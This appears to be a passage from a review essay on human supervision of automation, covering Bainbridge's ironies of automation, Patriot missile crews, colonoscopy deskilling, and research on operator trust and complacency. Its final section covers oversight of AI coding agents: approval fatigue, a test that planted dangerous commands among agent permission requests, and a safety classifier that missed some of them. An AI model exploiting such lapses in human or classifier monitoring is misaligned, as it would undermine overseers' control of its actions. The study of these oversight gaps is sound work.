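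Sheridan and Hennessy assign normal running to the fast loop, minor faults to the medium loop, and major faults, start-ups and shutdowns to the slow loop. The slow loop is awkward for major faults because they can require quick diagnosis. At Three Mile Island, the crew had less than two hours to discover that their understanding of the plant was wrong.

The report also includes a diagram of what can go wrong when the operator and the computers have different information. If the control-room computer uses an automatic function that the operator has never heard of, the operator may think the action is a mistake. If the operator knows something about the plant that nobody has programmed into the computer, the operator has to find a way to enter it.

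### Designing ahead of knowledge

The workshop's members called themselves "neophytes" at designing such systems. They knew little about operators' strategies, how to divide the work, or how errors arose between person and computer. They thought government and industry were adopting the technology because it was available, whether or not anyone knew how to design with it.

They also explained why no single model was enough. Each existing model described one function, such as monitoring or planning, and nobody had applied any of them to more than one of a plant's three main conditions (starting and stopping, normal running, and faults). Researchers could model what Rasmussen called skill-based and rule-based behaviour, but not the reasoning that an unfamiliar fault requires. The workshop judged a decade of modelling "not very promising" as a source of predictions that designers could use.

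Better experiments would be hard to run. Students could not stand in for operators in studies of decision making, and Stassen estimated that a person needed 100 to 400 hours of practice to develop typical control strategies. Researchers could study real accidents, but one team had spent nearly 120 hours on the decisions in each of four events at nuclear plants. A simulator can produce an emergency on demand, but frequent emergencies are no longer rare events, and people may react to them differently. This last problem affects nearly all the later evidence on whether supervisors can take over.

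The workshop recommended giving well-defined tasks to the computer and ill-defined ones to the person, rather than automating whatever engineers could. The two policies may leave the person with much the same job, however, since the tasks engineers can define well are mostly the ones they can automate. The workshop's list of open questions cited Bainbridge's conference paper and included how supervisors could keep the skills they would need when automation failed.

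### What designers leave to the operator

Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one might expect. She began with designers who try to remove the operator from the system because they see operators as unreliable and inefficient. She thought the designers' own errors could be a major source of trouble in running a plant. She admitted that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them because the figures were hard to interpret.

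A designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves that operator every task the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, with little support for any of them. Most consist of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires physical skill at the controls, which fades without use, especially the sense of how much to move a control and when. A former expert may therefore overshoot, as beginners did with Crossman and Cooke's water bath. An operator who has only watched the boiler for several years may open the valve too far and then close it too far, making the water level swing. The operator then has the extra work of correcting the swings, and cannot easily tell whether they come from a fault in the boiler or from clumsy control.

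The operator also needs to understand the process well enough to invent a response to an unusual fault. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge thought that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching alone would not provide it. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

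Even an expert needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a computer within a minute must act on much less information.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's research on vigilance to argue that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm is therefore needed to detect them, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some companies made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called the basic task "humanly impossible", which overstates the evidence, since the people in Mackworth's studies still caught most of the signals.

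Supervision poses a further problem when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person. The computer works faster and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. It is unclear why human judgment that was not good enough to make the decisions should be good enough to approve them.

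These points lead to her main conclusion. An operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual treatment. The operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has probably made the operator less skilled, and taking over adds work.

Bainbridge's argument is persuasive, but she largely inferred it from research on learning, memory and vigilance. She offered no case in which anyone had measured operators' skills before and after automation. Her most vivid evidence about operators' attitudes was an anecdote about a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual.

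### Her remedies and their limits

Bainbridge's advice on emergencies depended on how quickly a process can go wrong and how much it costs to stop.

| Situation | Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | Let the automatic system shut the process down | Does not help an aircraft in flight or a process that is costly to stop |
| The process can wait several minutes | Let the operator work out what is happening and shut it down by hand | The operator starts without an overview |
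| The operator has less time | Practise a few responses until they need no thought, to "buy time" | The practice has to cover every category of failure |
| The process fails within seconds, without warning | Rely on an automatic response | If a failure would be unacceptable and no reliable response is possible, nobody should build the plant |

Bainbridge suggested that operators could preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that idea was "laughable", she said, the company had to provide practice on a simulator. A simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of the process, but operators needed an expensive, realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

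Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might require the most spending on training.

A company that follows this advice gives up some of the savings that automation was meant to bring. The workshop had noticed the same conflict between doing a job by hand to preserve a skill and leaving it to the computer for efficiency. It recommended that the organisation set an explicit policy and stick to it when evaluating operators, who would otherwise have to resolve the conflict themselves.

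Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Suppose a leak develops in the pipe feeding the boiler, and the computer compensates by opening the valve one percentage point every minute. The water level stays at 50 per cent for 40 minutes, until the valve is fully open, and then it falls. An alarm that sounded when the valve passed 70 per cent would warn the operator half an hour before the level fell. Norman made a similar argument about China Airlines Flight 006 seven years later. But each alarm adds to the total, and Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse operators.

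Bainbridge doubted that better displays were a solution. A screen can show the operator what each reading should be, but the operator will not keep watching it if the computer rarely fails. A computer that can calculate the correct values can also do the monitoring. She also wondered whether operators would learn less about a plant from a display so clear that they never had to think about it. The six-month test of Vicente's ecological display suggests otherwise, though it was very small.

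In Bainbridge's last group of remedies, the operator kept doing the work and the computer helped. Experiments suggested that this was useful mainly when the operator was busy. Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In another of Ephrath's studies, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer too. If a computer takes over tasks as the workload rises, the operator has to know which tasks it has taken, or some will go undone, as in a badly organised team.

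### Patriot crews in Iraq

The 2003 invasion of Iraq gave the US Army its own reason to return to these questions. Its Patriot missile batteries could identify and engage targets automatically while a crew monitored the system. They worked well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Those two incidents made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war.

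According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the Army's review began in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, the chief of air defence artillery, was worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". A team from the Army Research Laboratory, led by the psychologist John Hawley, spent that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and observing training. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) set out the general lessons. It applied Bainbridge's argument to air defence and also concluded that supervisors of automation need more skill than the operators before them.

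The official boards of inquiry had criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Hawley and colleagues explain this by dividing the job into three kinds of knowledge:

- the facts and rules of air defence
- how to analyse a situation and decide what to do
- how to carry out the decision with the system's buttons and menus

Crews learned facts in a classroom and practiced operating the controls in a simulator, but had little practice in making decisions. This closely matches Bainbridge's complaint that people are trained to follow instructions and then expected to show intelligence. Hawley and colleagues recommended realistic scenarios, a review after each exercise, and enough time to develop expertise. They also cited research suggesting that highly skilled people can step back from a task and quickly rebuild their understanding of it, so training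 may reduce the handicap that Bainbridge described.

The Patriot case supports Bainbridge's claim that operators need skill better than her claim that their skill decays, because the crews had apparently never received enough training in judgment to have much to lose. Hawley and colleagues agreed with her, but this is not independent confirmation, since they were writing an introduction for commanders and designers that drew largely on published research, including her paper. They also called sustained watching difficult, where she had called it impossible. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank that published Hawley's later account, describes a complex mix of human and machine failures behind the deaths. The system had put friendly aircraft in the wrong category, and a better-trained crew might not have caught every such error in time.

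### People kept out of the control loop

Laboratory experiments can separate two of Bainbridge's explanations, loss of skill over years and lack of an up-to-date picture. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then made the program fail. They also measured situation awareness, which Endsley defines as noticing what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

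People who had relied on the program took longer to make decisions after it failed and had lower situation awareness. The loss depended on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped actively working through the information and were passively receiving it. The handicap appeared within an experiment, so years of disuse cannot explain it. This makes it good evidence for Bainbridge's point that operators who take over lack a current picture of the process.

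*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* complicates the remedy of keeping people involved at some intermediate level. In that simulated task, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions while it worked, but this also made recovery worse when it failed. The division of work that performs best on a normal day may therefore perform worst in a breakdown. Hawley and colleagues cite a related experiment by Ericka Rovira and others, in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed. That fits Bainbridge's irony about successful systems, although failures were far more frequent in all these experiments than in a good plant.

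### Endoscopists without their software

Colonoscopy allows a more direct test of whether working with a computer weakens unaided performance. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The endoscopist still does the whole examination, so in Wiener and Curry's terms the software automates monitoring and leaves control with the person.

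Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The drop was unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

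Other measures were less clear. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could have been chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a large effect.

Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025), a reporter for Fortune, that the result was a surprise, and suspected that over-reliance on the software was part of the explanation. This seems likelier than a loss of skill. The endoscopists averaged about 27 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the months studied, excluding an initial period, they did about 39 examinations each with the software. So few examinations could hardly have worn away such a long-practised skill, but they might have changed how carefully the doctors searched.

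The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes this criticism and lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. Its search found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

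A larger study found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they had it and after it was removed. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

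| Endoscopists | Before (%) | With software (%) | After removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (six) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Inexperienced (seven) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The results are precise enough to make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely in either group. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another study of such software, also calls that study's results reassuring.

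The Norwegian study also has gaps. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the software was removed, and polyps of a certain size are only a stand-in for adenomas. The Norwegian doctors also lost the software altogether, while the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it and may have found it harder to keep adjusting how they searched. The evidence for a lasting loss is currently weak.

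All the doctors in both studies had done colonoscopies without the software before they used it. Bainbridge was most concerned about the next generation of workers, who learn a job with the automation already in place. Testing that concern would require doctors who had trained with the software from the beginning and then had to work without it.

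## Operators' trust in automation, and complacency, from 1976

In 1976, the manual for sorting NASA's confidential aviation incident reports included the category "complacency". *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives its definition as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The term would also describe the Polish endoscopists if they searched less carefully once they were used to their software.

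The definition of complacency combines a feeling, a behaviour and a judgement about whether the feeling was justified. An incident report can usually establish only that somebody failed to notice something. The pilots of Flight 401 did not look at their altimeters while they struggled with a warning light, and a reader could call them complacent about the autopilot or just busy. It is also easy to call a crew complacent after an accident, because by then everyone knows where they should have looked. Wiener questioned in the title of a 1981 paper whether the term was useful for air safety.

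Some researchers studied why operators trust a machine, and others tested whether people stop watching one that rarely fails.

### Deserved and undeserved trust

An operator's trust in automation is the expectation that it will do its job, and that expectation can be wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy reported the 1983 workshop's view that "it is the perception of trustworthiness that determines operator behavior", regardless of how trustworthy the system is. Operators who doubt a good controller keep checking its minor functions, and past a certain point prefer to do the job by hand, while those who trust a poor one leave it alone until it fails.

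The workshop also distinguished predicting a system's behavior from liking it. A crew that knows a pump will trip on the coldest nights can keep a spare running, but it can't plan around trips that are just as frequent and follow no pattern.

Sheridan and Hennessy expected novices to distrust a new system, and they thought this distrust was usually sensible, partly because novices are unreliable themselves. But they cited a 1982 study by Wood in which fairly new operators let a computer do a task even though evidence in front of them showed that they could do it better and faster themselves. They also doubted that letting operators see how a system works would always increase their trust. This is no reason to hide how a system works, since seeing how a bad system works ought to reduce trust in it.

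Participants at the workshop asked for a theory of trust. Bonnie Muir, who worked with Moray at the University of Toronto, published one in 1987 that drew on research on trust between people. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described trust as a set of expectations that the natural and moral order will continue, that people will do their jobs competently, and that they will put others' interests first when duty requires it. The psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna had studied couples, and thought that trust was based first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith.

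The stages of trust between couples, which are predictability, dependability and faith, apply fairly easily to a boiler controller. The controller is predictable if it responds the same way every time, and dependable if it has also handled trouble, such as a sudden fall in demand. Faith is the belief that it will handle new situations. Supervisors need some faith because nobody can test a plant in every possible emergency.

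Muir advised designers to aim for trust that matches the machine's real ability, which she called calibration, rather than simply trying to increase trust. In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the two ways of missing this target, calling too much reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse".

### The pasteurization plant

Muir tested the theory with a computer simulation of a pasteurization plant. Liquid that stayed too cool had to be reheated, and overheating spoiled it. Participants could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and could switch between the two. This made the task more like real supervision than one in which the experimenter decides when to use the automation. The experimenters introduced errors into the automation and asked participants to rate how much they trusted it.

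In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray describe two experiments in which participants' trust rested mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even an error that did not affect the plant's output. This reaction is understandable, because operators can learn from a harmless error how the controller may behave next time.

Participants who saw one function of a controller go wrong came to distrust its other function too, but they still trusted independent controllers in the same plant. With a few notable exceptions, trust changed very little with experience. Participants used the controllers they trusted and took over from those they did not. The more they trusted a controller, the less they monitored it.

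Muir and Moray had predicted that trust would begin with predictability and end with faith, but their data suggested the reverse, according to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a later study that used a reprogrammed pasteurizer to test the question again. The reverse order makes some sense. Someone who has never used a machine has no record to predict from, so early trust may come from a general belief in the people who designed it.

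### Trust against self-confidence

John Lee, another of Moray's students, studied how trust changes from one run of the plant to the next. Lee and Moray reported in 1992 that trust fell when a pump developed a fault and recovered gradually afterwards. In their model, trust depends on the operator's previous trust in the automation, the plant's latest performance, and whether there has been a fault. Because past trust carries over, one good run does not fully restore trust after a bad one. For example, if a fault lowers a trust rating from 8 to 4 and each good run closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap, the rating will be 5.6 after one run, 6.6 after two and 7.1 after three.

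Whether operators took manual control depended on their confidence in themselves as well as their trust in the automation. Two operators may trust a controller equally, and one may still take over because he or she expects to do better. Lee examined both attitudes in a 1992 doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, and Lee and Moray published an article with the same title in 1994. In general, operators used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and took over when the opposite was true.

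A simplified version of the rule gives the chance that an operator will choose automatic control:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a(T − S) + b))

Here T is trust and S is self-confidence, both on the same rating scale. The value of a sets how strongly the difference between them affects the operator's choice, and b is the operator's own bias, towards automatic control if positive and manual control if negative. With a at 1 and b at 0, an operator who rates trust at 7 and self-confidence at 5 chooses automatic control 88 per cent of the time. If the ratings are reversed, the operator chooses it 12 per cent of the time. With a still at 1 but b at −2, the operator is equally likely to choose either mode only when trust is two points higher than self-confidence.

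Lee and Moray had to include operators' personal leanings in their model to fit the data. The full model, which also allowed for changes in trust and self-confidence over time, accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in the use of the plant's three controllers. This is a close fit for a model of human choice, but the data came from a simulator in which switching was easy and mistakes harmed nobody.

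Bainbridge wanted operators to control the process by hand for part of every shift. If this practice makes them more confident, Lee and Moray's model predicts that they will also take over from the computer more often, which helps only when they can do better than the computer. Lee and Moray therefore wanted operators' self-confidence to match their abilities, just as their trust should match the automation's abilities.

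An operator who takes over from an automatic controller may also have trouble regaining trust in it, because someone doing the job by hand gets no evidence that the controller has recovered. A single early fault could therefore lead to lasting disuse.

### Do people stop watching?

Muir and Moray's finding that trust reduced monitoring suggests that too much trust is also a danger. In Borys and Wittenberg, Moray describes how an operator who finds a system reliable comes to trust it more and monitor it less, eventually reaching what others have called complacency. He adds that operators have to monitor a process frequently for their trust to match its real performance. Operators who trust a system too much therefore see less of the evidence that could correct their trust.

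McCandlish had suspected in 1966 that routines made subjects careless, but recorded too few errors to show it. In 1989 Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone looked for the effect in a simulated air traffic control task. Some participants had a computer aid that warned them of possible collisions, and others had to find these alone. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. People with the aid were slower to notice the first failure but did about as well as the others on the second, so the study gave little support to the idea that complacency builds up with time.

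Parasuraman and his colleagues suspected that the participants in that study had too little else to do. In an experiment they reported in 1992, 24 adults used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer, steering a marker and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored four gauges. A needle moved away from its normal position 16 times every ten minutes. The automation usually detected this, showed a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, no warning appeared, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

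For a quarter of the participants, the automation always caught 14 of the 16 faults, and for another quarter it always caught 9. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who first meet a device in one setting may form a fixed view of it that later encounters only reinforce. They expected automation that never varied to encourage such a view.

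The groups were about equally good at detecting faults by hand, and in the first ten minutes with the automation, people with constant and varying reliability did not differ significantly. After that, people with varying reliability did significantly better in every period. They were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults the automation missed after about 40 minutes, while those with constant reliability still caught a much smaller share.

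In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. Participants who had used constant automation improved but still did not catch up. It made no difference whether their automation had always been good or always poor. The poor version left people seven faults to find every ten minutes and the good version only two, so a shortage of faults alone cannot explain the result.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, extended the work to 40 people in two experiments. People caught the failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This probably explains Thackray and Touchstone's result. It also counts against treating complacency as a trait of lazy people, since participants missed faults when they had other work to do.

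Even the more reliable automation in this experiment missed one fault in eight, which no airline would accept in an autopilot. The researchers thought that people could still be poorly prepared to respond if equipment that was more than 99 per cent reliable failed completely, but they had not tested this.

### What a missed fault proves

In work published from 2000 onwards, Moray and the Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that these experiments measured the wrong thing. Nobody can watch several instruments at once, so even an ideal observer will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. Missing the fault proves complacency only if the observer looked less often than the best strategy requires. Moray later proposed calling observers who look too seldom complacent, those who look too often sceptical, and those who look as often as the task requires "eutactic".

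In a simplified version of the gauge task, one glance takes in all four gauges and reveals any fault present, and each fault lasts ten seconds. An operator who glances every ten seconds catches every fault, and one who glances every twenty seconds catches half. The good automation misses two faults in 600 seconds, so the operator finds an average of 0.033 faults per glance. The poor automation misses seven, so the average is 0.117.

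If catching a fault earns 100 points, a glance at the gauges is worth 3.3 points with the good automation and 11.7 with the poor. If each glance loses 1 point on the other tasks, the best strategy with either automation is to glance every ten seconds. If each glance loses 5 points, the best strategy with the good automation is never to look, and a person who follows it will miss every fault without being complacent.

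The 1992 report describes no such values. During training, the researchers asked people to give all three tasks equal attention, then told them to focus on steering and fuel while still supervising the gauges. People who followed this instruction had good reason to look at the gauges less, and the detection rates do not show whether they looked too rarely.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a way to judge this by assigning penalties to how people divide their attention in this kind of simulation. The model's best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, as in the case above where glances take little effort. When the researchers applied the model to earlier results, people using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over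 time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. This conclusion depends on the penalties the researchers chose, though the method required them to state those penalties.

### Measuring where people look

Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tested professional air traffic controllers in a study published in 2005. The controllers detected a conflict less often when an aid failed to point it out than when they worked without the aid. Eye tracking showed that those who missed it had looked at the radar display less. This answers part of Moray and Inagaki's objection by showing that people changed how they looked and did not merely have bad luck.

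In 2008 Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey reported an experiment in which engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with the help of an aid that diagnosed faults. As a standard for the students' checking, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need to confirm each diagnosis. The students checked fewer readings than that, although those who had seen the aid fail in training checked more than the others. However, if the aid is nearly always right and the other work is urgent, a student who confirmed everything would be checking more than is best, which Moray called scepticism.

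*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) describes a test in which 96 people watched several automated displays with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 per cent. Eye tracking showed that they spread their attention fairly equally among the displays. They were about two and a half times as likely to miss a failure when the automation stayed silent as when it gave a false alarm. An operator has to look for a silent failure, whereas a false alarm draws attention. They also did worse when their workload was high.

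Giving each display equal attention seems wrong if people should watch the least reliable one most, but it may be right if the best strategy does not depend on reliability, as in the sampling model. The study is another example of how hard it is to judge where people look without an agreed standard, even when a camera has recorded it.

Parasuraman and Manzey replied to the critics in a 2010 review. They accepted that researchers should measure attention directly, and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not remove it. They treat complacency as a way of dividing attention under load, which is a much better description than the 1976 manual's "self-satisfaction" but brings the concept closer to ordinary prioritising. The experiments show fairly well that busy people look less at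 what a machine is doing. Whether they look less than they should has a clear answer only where somebody has quantified the loss from each look and each failure.

### Supervising software agents

Programmers now face a similar choice many times a day. Coding agents are AI programs that write software and run commands on the programmer's computer, and many ask for permission before they act. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a survey in which 31 per cent of developers reported using agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59 per cent did.

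Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", where users of its coding agent gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure is not evidence of carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. They may check plans more carefully because a plan is easier to judge against what they wanted, or plans may be wrong more often than commands.

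In a controlled test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it presented as a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

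The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, they had less reason to look carefully than someone whose own files were at risk. The decline within a session may also have appeared because people who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. Even so, a quick reading is enough to detect a clearly dangerous command, and nearly seven in eight testers let it through.

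The value of careful reading outside the test depends on how rare dangerous commands are. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and reading each one takes 15 seconds, a programmer will spend about 42 hours reading for each dangerous command found. That time would be well spent if the command would have deleted a company's customer records, but not if it would have deleted a temporary file.

Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing most requests with an automatic classifier, which blocks commands that look dangerous and lets the others run. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the 1,053 planted commands. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. The change also brings back Bainbridge's question of who will notice when the alarm fails, because the classifier let 116 commands through and someone who no longer sees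 requests has even less reason to be watching. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Other data show what happens as people gain experience. The Decoder gives figures from a study that Anthropic published in February 2026:

| Behaviour | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets every action run without approval | About 20% | More than 40% |
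| Steps at which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

Here an experienced user is someone with roughly 750 sessions. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this user has moved from approving each action (level 5) towards letting the computer act and then inform them (level 7). According to Anthropic, new users rarely need to interrupt because they check every step beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong.

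A person who had simply stopped paying attention would interrupt less, so the figures do not fit the simplest idea of complacency. They do not rule it out, though, because an agent that runs unchecked has more chances to make mistakes, and those could explain the extra interruptions. People who have completed 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up after ten, and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

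Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they check the code agents write and the actions agents take. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Code can be inspected later, but a command may read a password file or delete data without leaving any trace in the finished program. The researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample, so the 61 per cent may not hold for developers in general, but the survey does show that a person who reviews code carefully can still be casual about approving actions.

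Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, which would explain the pattern even if knowing about incidents made no one careless. The freedom developers gave their agents also varied much more between people than between activities. The personal leanings Lee and Moray described would produce this variation, though the survey did not measure trust and self-confidence as they did.

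Self-reports are limited evidence of how people work with automation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites eye-tracking research in which developers looked longer at code labelled as coming from an AI model but did not review it more thoroughly overall, so their intentions and behaviour did not match. Wu and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although they had taken 19 per cent longer. Both findings fit the 1983 workshop's view that what people believe about a system can differ from how it performs.

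Most of the developers in the survey said that agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were that agents' actions should stay within limits, be visible or be possible to undo. An action that the user can undo does less harm when it goes wrong, so by the sampling calculations the user can safely look less often.
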